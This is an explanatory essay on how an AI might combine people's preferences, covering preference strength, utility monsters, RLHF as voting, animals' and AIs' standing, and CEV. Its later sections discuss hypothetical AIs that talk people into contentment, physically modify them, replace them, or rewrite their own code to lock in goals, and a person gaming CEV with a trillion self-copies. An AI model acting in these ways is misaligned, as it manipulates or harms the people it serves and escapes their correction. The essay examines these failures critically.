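If the strength of a preference is a real quantity, perhaps an AI could measure it. Tomasik compares a decision to an election in which groups of neurons vote for different actions. If 55 per cent of the votes are for staying up to answer an online comment and 45 per cent are for going to bed, the preference for staying up is weak. The preference for pulling a hand out of scalding water is much stronger, because it wins by a much larger margin and many more neurons vote.

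This would give Alice and Bob a common unit, but the unit needs a justification too. The AI could count neurons, signals or something else, and a person might get more influence just for having a bigger brain. Wanting and liking also seem to depend on different brain systems, so the AI would have to decide how much each counts.

Brain measurements might also contradict a person's own choice. Tomasik imagines that your neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, even though you refuse. He calls overriding your refusal "neural authoritarianism" and is inclined to respect your choice. Someone who agrees with him can still use brain measurements to compare you with other people, but has to explain why they are reliable for comparisons when they got your own decision wrong.

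### Utility monsters

A common scale makes the AI vulnerable to utility monsters, the beings with overwhelmingly strong preferences whose influence Yudkowsky's auction was meant to limit. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

Suppose ten individuals share 100 units of resources. Nine of them gain 1 unit of utility from each unit of resources, and the tenth, a utility monster, gains 10. Total utility is highest if the monster gets everything. Even with diminishing returns, the monster can still get most of the resources. If an ordinary person's utility is the square root of their share and the monster's is ten times the square root of its share, the total is highest when the monster gets about 92 units and the others get less than one unit each.

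Giving everyone's utility function the same range or variance would solve this problem. After rescaling, the monster's utility function is the same as everyone else's, so each individual gets 10 units. This needn't stop the AI from helping people in need. If it sets the scales using all possible situations, the homeless girl still gets the coat, because freezing is near the bottom of her range and losing the price of a coat barely lowers the billionaire's position in his. But rescaling removes any difference in how intensely two people would feel in the same situation.

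Tomasik discusses a related case, a person who wouldn't accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's in a sum. Harsanyi's continuity condition excludes it, because this person wouldn't accept even the smallest chance of torture. Tomasik would treat the preference as extremely strong but finite. If everyone's preferences were then scaled to the same range, torture would be at 0 and nearly everything else very close to 1, so this person's ordinary wishes would have almost no influence.

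Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that people might be able to build something like the monster in Nozick's thought experiment. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. A digital mind might need few resources, run much faster than a brain, and have stronger preferences or more intense pleasures. It could also copy itself. Rescaling deals with strong preferences but not with copies, because each copy gets the same influence as a person. If a digital mind and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, they would outnumber eight billion people after 33 days. So if digital minds count at all, a fair scale for comparing individuals isn't enough to keep humans from being outweighed.

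### Comparisons in AI training

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers to the same question. The developers fit a score to each answer to predict these choices, then train the model to give high-scoring answers.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters mildly prefer answer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B:

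| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 40 per cent | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.64 |

If raters always choose the answer they like better, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Training therefore favours A, although B's average utility is more than twice as high, because a single choice doesn't show how much the rater cares. This happens even though the utilities are already on a common scale.

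In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students about university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users gain a little, but the poorer students may not find out how to afford university. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

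The connection between RLHF and voting is older than chatbots. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace RLHF's key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, whose 1952 model of comparisons it uses. They add that many developers first reduce the raters' choices between each pair of answers to the majority's choice. Training then follows another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins and ignores the margins.

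The Borda count does compare people's preferences with one another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of alternatives that the person likes less. In the example with P, Q, R and S, Q gets 4.5 points and P gets 3.5 if a tie counts as half a win. Alice barely prefers Q to R and S, but Q earns as many points from her as it would if she strongly preferred it to both.

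Like equal variance, the Borda count depends on what else is on the list. Halpern and colleagues warn that this matters for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the other 40 prefer B, and a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B is added. The 60 now rank the answers A, B, paraphrase, and the 40 rank them B, paraphrase, A. If every rater compares every pair once, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 140. Adding the paraphrase has put B ahead, although nobody ranks the paraphrase first. Here the paraphrase happens to help the answer with the higher average, but a clumsy paraphrase of A would help A in the same way.

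### How much training can lose

Real raters are less consistent, and their hesitation contains some information about strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, if someone's utility for one answer is higher by *d*, the chance that they choose it is

1 / (1 + exp(−*βd*))

where *β* measures how reliably people choose what they like better. At *β* = 5, the mild majority in the example would choose B nearly four times in ten, while the other raters would almost always choose B. So B would win about 62 per cent of the comparisons. A comes out ahead only if *β* is above about 16.

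Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this model to work out how far training can fall short of the best average utility. They define "distortion" as the best achievable average divided by the average that the training achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) / (1 − exp(−*β*))

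when there are many possible answers.

An example shows why. At *β* = 5, suppose a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining four fifths value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. Then the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons:

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

The other answers also split their comparisons evenly with one another, so the data look like coin tosses. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. A method that can't identify the special answer will usually choose another and get only 40 per cent of the highest possible average utility.

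Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of giving answers scores, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the formula above, and for large *β* its worst case is at least about *β*:

| *β* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for RLHF |
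|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The limits on RLHF's distortion apply only if training can change the model freely. Developers normally require the trained model to stay close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. For example, if most of the comparisons involve an answer that the original model hardly ever gives, the scores fit that answer well but may rank the remaining answers in the wrong order, and the trained model can realistically choose only among those remaining answers. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same under this requirement. All these figures describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

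### Asking for more than a ranking

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that asking each person the same question repeatedly can recover the order of average utilities, because somebody who chooses A nine times out of ten cares more than somebody who chooses it six times out of ten. The number of repetitions needed depends on the smallest gap between two average utilities. If that gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, a simple method can need a hundred times as many repetitions, while their best methods need about twice as many. Existing datasets rarely include repeated answers. In January 2024, a dataset from the rating website LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

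However, Aiyer and Shao assume, as Gölz and colleagues do, that *β* is the same for everyone, which is another interpersonal comparison. If we doubled all of Alice's utilities and halved her *β*, she would answer every question in the same way. Assuming a shared *β* amounts to deciding that people who choose equally consistently care equally much, so someone who answers carelessly appears to care less.

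Money is another possible unit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments from five raters of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Training on these amounts reduced the error in predicting held-out judgments by 56 per cent compared with training on plain choices. Amounts of money can distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from corrected medical advice even if every rater prefers the correction in both cases. But a rich rater may offer ten dollars for an improvement that a poor rater wants just as much but would pay only one dollar for. Whitfill and Slocum use the equal-variance scale, dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. They present this as calibration, since they are trying to learn a single developer's preferences rather than to be fair to the raters.

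A chatbot can also avoid some comparisons by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to many overlapping groups of users. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the new method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If half the users like only one coffee and half like only another, serving everyone from the same mixture gives an average utility of at most 0.5, while serving each group its favourite gives 1. CEV could likewise give people different pizza toppings, but it could not resolve Chris and Dorothy's dispute over domino towers this way, because each cares about the whole universe.

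## Whose preferences count, and which of them?

Chris and Dorothy are alone in their universe, so nobody has to decide whose preferences to count, but the designer of an AI on Earth does. A preference utilitarian has no obvious reason to count only humans, since a hen that wants to leave its cage has a preference too. CEV extrapolates only the humans who are alive when the AI starts work, so even if it adds up their wishes, it doesn't count the hen's own preference. A designer also has to decide whether to count all of a person's preferences, including the cruel ones.

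### Who gets a say

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the legal term "standing" for having one's values included. He argues that designers can't leave the AI to decide who has standing, because it has to consult somebody to decide. Women in the United States, for instance, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers can also settle standing carelessly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and they quickly taught it obscenities.

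It is hard to decide whether some humans' preferences should count. Baum considers excluding violent psychopaths, just as some democracies deny convicted felons the vote, but he points out that ideas about who is mad have changed dramatically over time. He also discusses children, because about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Yudkowsky includes everyone alive, even infants, tribes that have never heard of AI, and frozen people whom medicine might one day revive.

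Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, extrapolating human values will reveal this and the AI can act on it. If the designers include animals from the start and this turns out to be a mistake, it may be permanent. Nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want, and he imagines animals outvoting humanity and choosing a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

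He notices that the same reasoning would let the people who build the AI extrapolate only themselves. If consulting everyone else is right, their extrapolated selves will want to do it, and other people's wishes might also contain something horrible. His case for including everyone is therefore mainly political. Living humans can support the project, tolerate it or get angry about it, and an equal say for everyone alive is a simple rule that they could accept without fighting over who rules the world. Animals can't withdraw their support, and neither can the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

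This is a good reason for humans to make peace with one another, but it doesn't show that a hen's preferences matter less. It also fits badly with including infants, who can't protest. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people would be jerkish, partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes, and partly because their relatives might take offence. Many animals will live in that future too, and some people would take offence on their behalf. Infants aren't easy to extrapolate either. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that a six-month-old's mind, extrapolated alone, might turn into a kind of super-infant, because nothing in it aims at becoming an adult.

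A preference utilitarian could count animals without extrapolating them very far. A hen's informed preference might just be what she would choose if she knew which grain was poisoned. The AI could give weight to her wish for more space without considering what she would do if she had great power.

Counting only living humans' preferences also gives people a motive to change who is alive. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people who want to influence such an AI could use fertility policy or even genocide.

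### Can humans vote on behalf of hens?

Yudkowsky tells people who care about animals to protect them with their own share of influence. Whether this works depends on how the AI combines preferences. Suppose 100 people each gain 1 from keeping 1,000 hens in cages, and each hen loses 5. If the hens count, the total is

100 × 1 − 1,000 × 5 = −4,900

and the cages go. If only humans count, the hens need a human to object. One extra person who minds each hen's loss 2 per cent as much as the hen does would object with a strength of

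0.02 × 5,000 = 100

which cancels everything the others gain. So under simple addition, a single moderately caring person can nearly do the job, provided that her concern grows with the number of hens.

In the auction, where each person has 100 tokens to spend across ten issues, the number of hens doesn't affect the result. If ordinary people spend 10 tokens each on keeping the cages and the hens' defenders spend all 100 on opposing them, the defenders win only if they make up more than one person in eleven. Equal budgets stop utility monsters from taking over, but they also stop anyone from giving a trillion hens more weight than one.

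Yudkowsky accepts that defenders must spend influence they could have used elsewhere. He thinks this is fair, because the programmers have no more reason to listen to them than to someone who doesn't care about animals. If ordinary people cared as little about keeping the cages as he expects, and spent only 1 token each on that, about one defender per hundred people would be enough.

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, thinks animals shouldn't have to rely on humans caring about them on reflection. He compares CEV with a version that extrapolates only men's values, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. On reflection the men might care about women as much as themselves, but most of us wouldn't accept the risk that they don't. Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater because people tend to care less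 about beings unlike themselves. His main evidence is factory farming. If men had treated women as farms treat hens, we would be even less willing to trust an AI that extrapolated only men's values. He proposes a "sentientist" CEV that directly takes the interests of all sentient beings into account, although he allows that other considerations might count against trying to build it.

Factory farming shows what people do when cruelty saves money and is mostly out of sight. Extrapolated people would know what happens in factory farms, and they could probably have meat without them. But some threats to animals don't depend on ignorance or on the price of meat. Moret, like Tomasik, worries about people who would spread wildlife to other planets, and these people might do so even if they knew how much the animals would suffer. Men eventually shared political power with women, but this is only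 partly reassuring, because women could campaign for the vote and animals can't.

If humans understood everything about hens and still didn't care, calling them wrong would require a standard. If that standard comes from human values, extrapolation should find it. A preference utilitarian instead holds that a preference matters no matter whose it is. The disagreement with CEV is then no longer about predicting what people would want, because the preference utilitarian would protect the hens even if every extrapolated human were indifferent to them, and CEV wouldn't.

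### What do we owe Clippy?

Clippy, a stock character in discussions of AI risk, is an AI that wants only paperclips. Preference utilitarianism gives weight to what Clippy wants, because under that theory a wish doesn't have to be sensible to count. Plenty of people want an expensive watch, and it's hard to say why that wish should count for more than a wish for a paperclip. On this view, the strangeness of what AIs want doesn't make a universe full of satisfied AIs worse than one full of equally satisfied humans. Giving AIs human goals would still matter to the humans who would otherwise die, but it wouldn't be valuable for its own sake. Under CEV, Clippy's wishes would count only if extrapolated humans wanted to be generous to it.

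Suppose Clippy lives in a distant galaxy, is conscious, and would be heartbroken to learn that a box of paperclips on Earth had rusted, though it will never find out. Keeping the box dry takes almost no effort and seems kind. Now suppose Clippy is instead an automated factory with excellent planning software and no consciousness. It pursues paperclips just as consistently, and a utility function describes its choices as well as it describes Fred's, but keeping the box dry no longer seems kind to anyone. If a preference counts only when a conscious being has it, something besides preference matters. If consciousness isn't required, preference utilitarianism needs another reason to exclude companies, or a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees.

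The problem gets worse as the number of Clippys (paperclip maximizers) grows. Suppose that melting down a hospital for its steel would reduce the preference satisfaction of 1,000 patients by 1,000 units each and increase each Clippy's by 0.01 units. With more than 100 million Clippys, adding up preferences favours melting down the hospital. Most people would reject preference utilitarianism rather than accept that conclusion.

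Copying could produce enough Clippys to outvote humanity. Baum thinks denying AIs standing merely for that reason would arguably be unjust, and he compares it to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by never building AIs that deserve standing. Baum replies that these may be some of the most capable AIs, so we would lose a lot by not building them.

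Humans might also give Clippy paperclips to avoid a war. The terms of this bargain would depend on Clippy's power, which has no bearing on a utilitarian sum. But power does matter in Yudkowsky's political argument for including living humans. If beings belong in the extrapolation base because they can object, a Clippy that can fight has a stronger claim to inclusion than a hen.

### Sadists and popular patients

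Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, even if a fully informed person would still have them. He understood utilitarianism to be based on goodwill towards everyone, so in his view it can't require anyone to help satisfy such preferences.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and objected to counting "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should get. Suppose Alice and Bob both need the last dose of a drug. Alice's preference for getting it has a strength of 10 and Bob's has a strength of 8, but three neighbours who dislike Alice each want Bob to have it, with a strength of 1. Bob gets the drug because the total is 11 for him and 10 for Alice. Dworkin objected that this doesn't treat people as equals, because what Alice gets depends on what others think of her. The objection also applies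 if the neighbours don't dislike Alice but are fond of Bob.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. Laundering removes some preferences before the AI adds up the rest, whereas rights limit what the AI may do with the total.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, says that Harsanyi's and Dworkin's arguments against counting external preferences haven't succeeded, and cites replies by H. L. A. Hart and R. M. Hare. He uses "external" more broadly than Dworkin, for any preference about something other than one's own experiences. His example is his wish for his daughters to be happy, whether or not he ever knows that they are. Many of our preferences are external in this sense, including some we are least willing to give up.

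Excluding all external preferences would also remove the hens' protection, because their defenders' wishes are about what happens to others. A designer who ignores all such wishes therefore can't rely on humans to speak for animals. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion avoids this problem, since wanting hens to have more space isn't malicious.

CEV filters out some preferences by the person's own standards. According to Yudkowsky, the AI should check whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition is. Fred's wish to kill Steve is excluded because Fred would reject it. Harsanyi would exclude the wish whether or not Fred rejected it. The two approaches therefore disagree about a sadist who understands himself perfectly and is happy to be a sadist. Extrapolation leaves his preference in place, and claiming that nobody would be like that after enough reflection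 assumes the problem away.

Yudkowsky considered having the AI extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He decided against it because somebody has to judge that compassion is better, and that judgment is already part of what the AI extrapolates from people. This is a good answer for people who judge compassion to be better, but the contented sadist does not.

### Wishes about things one never learns of

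In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, then forgets the meeting. Much later, the stranger recovers. If a person's life goes better whenever something he wants comes true, the recovery has improved Parfit's life, which he finds implausible.

A preference utilitarian can reply that the recovery satisfied a preference even if it did nothing for Parfit's well-being. But that reply brings back the double counting that worried Tomasik. If a million people see one patient on television and wish him well, his recovery counts for more than that of an equally sick patient nobody has heard of.

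Extrapolation helps with this because fully informed people would know about both patients, so a chance television appearance would make less difference. But it doesn't settle whether remote wishes should count at all, and it greatly increases their number, because someone who knows everything can have a wish about everything. CEV can hardly exclude remote wishes, since many people's wishes for humanity's future concern events long after their deaths.

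Rønnow-Rasmussen considers leaving them out by valuing only the pleasure people get when they experience a preference as fulfilled. If someone wants the rhinoceros to survive, its survival would then matter only through that person's experiences. He objects that if this pleasure is valuable, pleasure from other sources should be too, and the theory is no longer purely about preferences. It would also allow an AI to satisfy that person by lying convincingly about the rhinoceros's survival.

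### Past desires

Rønnow-Rasmussen is mainly concerned with past desires about the present. Suppose Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling, but now she is mildly in favour. If both her wishes count according to their strength, Tom should keep the house, even though she is the only person who still cares and she now wants him to sell it. In an extreme case of the same rule, a world in which everyone has died, but which contains everything they had wanted, could count as better than a world of living people whose wishes come true.

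Harsanyi avoided this by counting only what people want now. That makes the sister's case easy, but it gives no weight to a deathbed wish, or to someone's wish to give money to Oxfam later even if he has become too selfish to care by then. Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim tomorrow usually means that he wants to swim if he still feels like it, so his old desire is no problem once he changes his mind. The Oxfam donor's desire isn't conditional in this way.

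Rønnow-Rasmussen can't find a principle that justifies giving past desires reduced weight, although doing so sounds reasonable. Satisfying a preference is supposed to be valuable in itself, so its value shouldn't fall just because the person now wants the opposite.

Extrapolation solves some of these cases. If Tom's sister changed her mind because she learned that the roof was rotting, her earlier self would also have wanted to sell had she known. If she has only become less sentimental, there may be no mistake to correct. CEV then favours the living sister because it starts from people as they are now. It leaves out the dead because they can't object to being left out. This leaves open how much their wishes should count, although living people can ask the AI to honour them.

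### The selfish majority

The cruel preferences discussed so far belonged to a few individuals, but Yudkowsky also considered a selfish majority. In his 2004 example, 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The only harm to the voters is that the other 20 per cent hate the rule. Selfishness would stop the majority from voting for a hell they might end up in themselves, but it wouldn't protect the created minds.

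In Yudkowsky's later version, the selfish majority is 90 per cent, and he stipulates that any reasonable method of extrapolation would give the same result, which rules out the reply that the majority would change their minds if they knew more.

Adding up preferences doesn't forbid this. Let each of 90 selfish people gain 2 from the rule, and let each of the other 10 object with a strength of 10:

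90 × 2 − 10 × 10 = 80

The objectors would lose unless each of their preferences had a strength above 18. When preferences are simply added up, a wish to hurt someone counts in the same way as any other wish, such as wanting mushrooms on a pizza.

The victims aren't in CEV's extrapolation base. If one created mind suffers a loss of 100 and the AI counts it, the total falls to −20 and the rule fails. A preference utilitarian who includes such minds can therefore object on grounds that CEV doesn't provide, although whether to count beings who don't exist yet is itself a difficult question. The objection still depends on the numbers, because if eight billion people each gained 0.001 from watching, their total gain of eight million would outweigh a victim's loss of one million.

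Harsanyi's exclusion would rule out the spectators' enjoyment, however many spectators there were. It wouldn't necessarily rule out the 2004 vote, because the voters needn't be malicious. They may just want to use their own computers without restrictions and not care what happens to anybody inside, and removing spiteful preferences wouldn't make them care.

The people who control the AI might belong to the minority. Yudkowsky reviews their reasons for letting everyone decide and finds that this case could undermine all of them. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the created minds. He assumes that the majority never supported the project or even chose to permit it, so the builders wouldn't be betraying supporters. They also couldn't tell themselves that a wiser process had corrected them, since the result would still be horrible by their own extrapolated standards. He later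 suggested a staged check on the outcome for such cases.

Yudkowsky doubted that things were this bad. In 2004 he guessed that most people have some wish to be better, though he called his reasoning on this point "worthless" because it was only intuition. He also argued that anyone disgusted by humanity is judging it by a standard that comes from a human mind, where extrapolation can find it. But that standard might exist in only a tenth of human minds.

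### Why not start with a bill of rights?

The designers could forbid the AI to allow the torture of any mind. A reader named Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a procedure that left such torture possible. Yudkowsky agreed that it was possible but wouldn't put a bill of rights into the initial dynamic.

He argued that the AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't believe in a right, writing it into the AI gives a minority power over everyone else, which he regarded as taking over the world. As a test, he asked what rule we would want al-Qaeda programmers to follow if they were building the AI. We wouldn't want them to write in whatever they felt sure of. He also expected that if he listed ten rights, he would "get at least three Wrong".

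He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself when it replaced the initial dynamic, and might make the bill binding forever. He predicted that the majority would say afterwards that nobody should have put those rights to a vote.

This argument is stronger against a list of ten rights than against a single ban on torture. Wrongly including the ban would deprive the selfish of some enjoyment, but if it is wrongly left out, the victims may lose everything. Yudkowsky's own rule that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about seems to favour the ban.

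But even one ban needs definitions of "mind" and "torture", and a superintelligence might apply them in ways the designers didn't expect. Yudkowsky worried that the AI might have to simulate people in so much detail that the simulations became people, and that forbidding this might bias the extrapolation, including its answer about which simulations are sentient. A permanent ban would make any bad definition permanent, but if humanity could repeal the ban, the selfish majority could do so in the first vote.

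## What if the AI can change people's preferences or create new people?

Adding up preferences is easiest when the same people keep wanting the same things. A superintelligent AI could change what people want or create new people who want something else. In 2007, a user called DanielLC asked on an online utilitarian forum whether it wouldn't be much easier to make people's preferences match the universe by changing the preferences. *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (Wei Dai, 2010), a LessWrong post, turned this question into an argument about how to program a friendly AI.

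### Replacing the ten

Suppose the world contains ten people, each with a satisfaction level of 0.6, where 1 means getting everything they want. The AI's goal is to maximize the total satisfaction of everyone who ever lives. It could leave the ten alone, talk them into being content with what they have, or let them die and spend their resources on a thousand new people, each of whom needs only a hundredth as much to be perfectly content.

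| What the AI does | Total for everyone who ever lives | Total by the ten's present wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ten alone | 6 | 6 |
| Talks them into contentment | 10 | 2 |
| Replaces them | 1,000 | 0 |

The last column assumes that each of the ten currently values dying at 0 and being talked into contentment at 0.2. They would rather be left alone, but the AI replaces them.

One commenter replied that the AI can't satisfy people by changing their preferences if they prefer not to have them changed. This reply holds if the AI counts only people's present preferences. But if it also counts their future preferences, people will no longer object once the AI has changed them, and they may then be content for a very long time.

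Another commenter saw less harm in persuasion, because people have long recommended learning to enjoy life as you find it and because persuasion probably has strong limits. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's political attitudes more than elite debaters did and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. A third commenter pointed out that if arguments failed, the AI could modify people physically.

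A former heroin addict in the thread remembered noticing that he was failing out of school and slowly dying, and not caring as long as he had the drug. An AI that always served people's latest preferences might lead everyone into a similar state. Another participant replied that people who could choose their own preferences would mostly resist this, since there are many more books about overcoming temptation than about learning to be happily poor. That is a reason to trust people with their own preferences, but it doesn't show that an AI could safely choose for them.

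### Serving only the living

Wei Dai then considers an AI that counts only the people who exist at the time of each decision. If it follows their present wishes, it uses the last column of the table and leaves the ten alone. But its goal now changes whenever someone is born or dies.

Suppose the ten people want to keep a forest forever, and each values that future at 0.6. The AI predicts that in thirty years a new generation will want to clear the forest for farmland. If the AI serves whoever is alive, it will clear the forest then, a future each of the ten values at 0.4. Under the AI's present goal, keeping the forest scores 6 and clearing it later scores 4. The AI can gain the extra 2 by rewriting its own code to serve these ten people forever.

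The rewritten AI is consistent, but Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the whole future to depend on "those who happen to be alive at some arbitrary point in time". One commenter found this acceptable because many living people care about future people. Another thought only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself, because a goal that changes with time is a different function from a fixed one, and an AI that understood the changing goal would have no reason to adopt the fixed one.

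That objection is right about an AI whose goal is for the people of every period to be satisfied by their own standards, since it has no reason to favour today's ten over the farmers. But its present goal then includes the satisfaction of future people, which it can increase by making them easy to please. So this AI doesn't need to rewrite itself, but it has DanielLC's problem again.

Another suggestion was to judge each action by its effect on people's current preferences, ignore any change in the preferences themselves, and add a large penalty for deaths. Other commenters pointed out that an AI might freeze a dying woman to save her life and then disregard her because a frozen person has no current preferences. They also noted that the rule didn't stop the AI from rewriting itself. The commenter who had proposed the rule agreed that it "just doesn't work". Giving absolute priority to avoiding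 killing doesn't work either, because tiny differences in the risk of death would then decide every question, even though people accept such risks whenever they drive to the shops.

### Everyone who could exist

The economist Robin Hanson would count everyone who has lived, will live or could live. If the AI counted all of them from the start, births and deaths wouldn't change its goal. In the thread, he calls his view "dealism" and asks how wide a deal the AI should carry out. He thinks that if the designers leave out possible people, they might next leave out future people, then animals, and eventually everyone except themselves and their friends.

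But if the AI gives equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences, they cancel out. For every possible person who values an outcome at 5, there is another who values it at −5. The total is 0 for every outcome, so the AI has no reason to do anything unless somebody chooses unequal weights.

Under Hanson's idea of a deal, creatures get weight because they have something to offer, or because others who have something to offer care about them. Wei Dai took this to mean that people's influence over the AI would depend on how much they helped to build it and how much the helpers cared about everyone else. Merely possible people can't help to build anything, so the deal gives them only the influence that living people choose to give them. It doesn't require the AI to count everyone who could exist.

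### Does CEV avoid the problem?

CEV uses a fixed extrapolation base, the people alive when the AI starts, chosen mostly for the political reasons Yudkowsky gave. The AI extrapolates their wishes before it acts. Replacing them or changing their minds later wouldn't improve its score, because the original people's extrapolated wishes remain the standard. This is much like the rewritten AI that serves the ten forever, except that the designers fix the group deliberately and the AI goes by what its members would want after learning and reflection.

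The AI still has to find out what people want, and doing so may change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. They may also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Extrapolation should correct for the wording in the medical example, because an informed person would see that the two descriptions are equivalent. But if someone had no settled preference before the AI asked, the AI's choice of question helps create the answer.

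The fixed base also puts later generations at a disadvantage. The farmers will live under the AI, but their wish to clear the forest counts only if the ten, once extrapolated, want it to count. The ten might love their grandchildren and still think clearing the forest would be a terrible mistake. One commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that nothing is missing, since people already care deeply about future people, and that adding anything else would be as arbitrary as adding the wishes of a random paperclip maximiser. But the farmers will exist and the AI's decisions will shape their lives, so including their wishes wouldn't be arbitrary in that way.

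CEV does allow the living to replace the initial dynamic, so they could give every new generation a vote. They would then face Wei Dai's problem themselves, because people who wanted more votes could create more voters. Another commenter proposed that only existing people, never the AI, should decide which new people to create. The AI then couldn't replace the ten, but one of the ten could still fill the world with supporters.

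### A trillion Dr Evils

Somebody could also do this before the AI starts. *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (Wei Dai, 2010) is a short story set in 2045. Dr Evil learns that a rival team will start CEV in a week. He can scan his brain and run it as a computer program, and he assumes that CEV counts such an "upload" as human. He makes a trillion copies of himself. The copies are nearly identical, so he can compress them into a small archive, and he gives each one a unique experience in case CEV ignores exact duplicates. With eight billion other people in the world, the rest of humanity now has

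8 billion / 1,008 billion ≈ 0.8 per cent

of the weight.

The trick works because CEV, like preference utilitarianism, aims to give people what they want and counts each of them equally. Bargaining doesn't prevent it. Suppose the AI uses Nash's rule with the status quo as the disagreement point, everyone values resources in proportion to their amount, and every copy wants the resources to go to Dr Evil. Humans could refuse any deal that left them worse off, but Dr Evil would still get about 99 per cent of the gains.

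Commenters tried to fix the way people are counted. One suggested counting hours of unique experience instead of people. If Dr Evil has lived for 300,000 hours, a copy with one new hour counts as 1/300,000 of a person, so a trillion copies count as about 3.3 million people. That commenter worried that ten trillion copies would be enough to overwhelm humanity, but they would count as only 33 million people. Dr Evil would need more than two quadrillion copies to outweigh humanity, so the rule makes his plan much harder but doesn't rule it out.

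Another idea was to let each further copy with the same goal count for a tenth as much as the one before. However many copies he made, their total weight could never exceed

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9

But ordinary people also share goals. If a billion people want much the same quiet life, they would count for little more than one recluse who wants something unusual.

The designers could use the population at an earlier date, such as 2000, but someone could then ask why it is fair to reward the groups that had the most children between 1900 and 2000. One commenter would disregard only deliberate changes in numbers. Another replied that nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to make up for the ones Rome killed. A third suggested the date when the idea of CEV was introduced, because nobody could have cheated before then. If that means May 2004, that date would now exclude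 everyone under about 22.

Copying people would be pointless if the AI counted all the humans who could have existed, but Wei Dai answered that the AI would then need a definition of "human" that covers possible minds. It might accept any mind close enough to a prototype. Designers who choose the prototype can get whatever result they like, and if they use the average of existing humans, Dr Evil's copies shift the average.

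Scott Alexander at first proposed that the AI commit to destroying the copies of anyone who tried this, which would deter people and so increase utility. Wei Dai asked whose utility it would increase, since Dr Evil already has 99 per cent of the weight. Alexander agreed he had been wrong.

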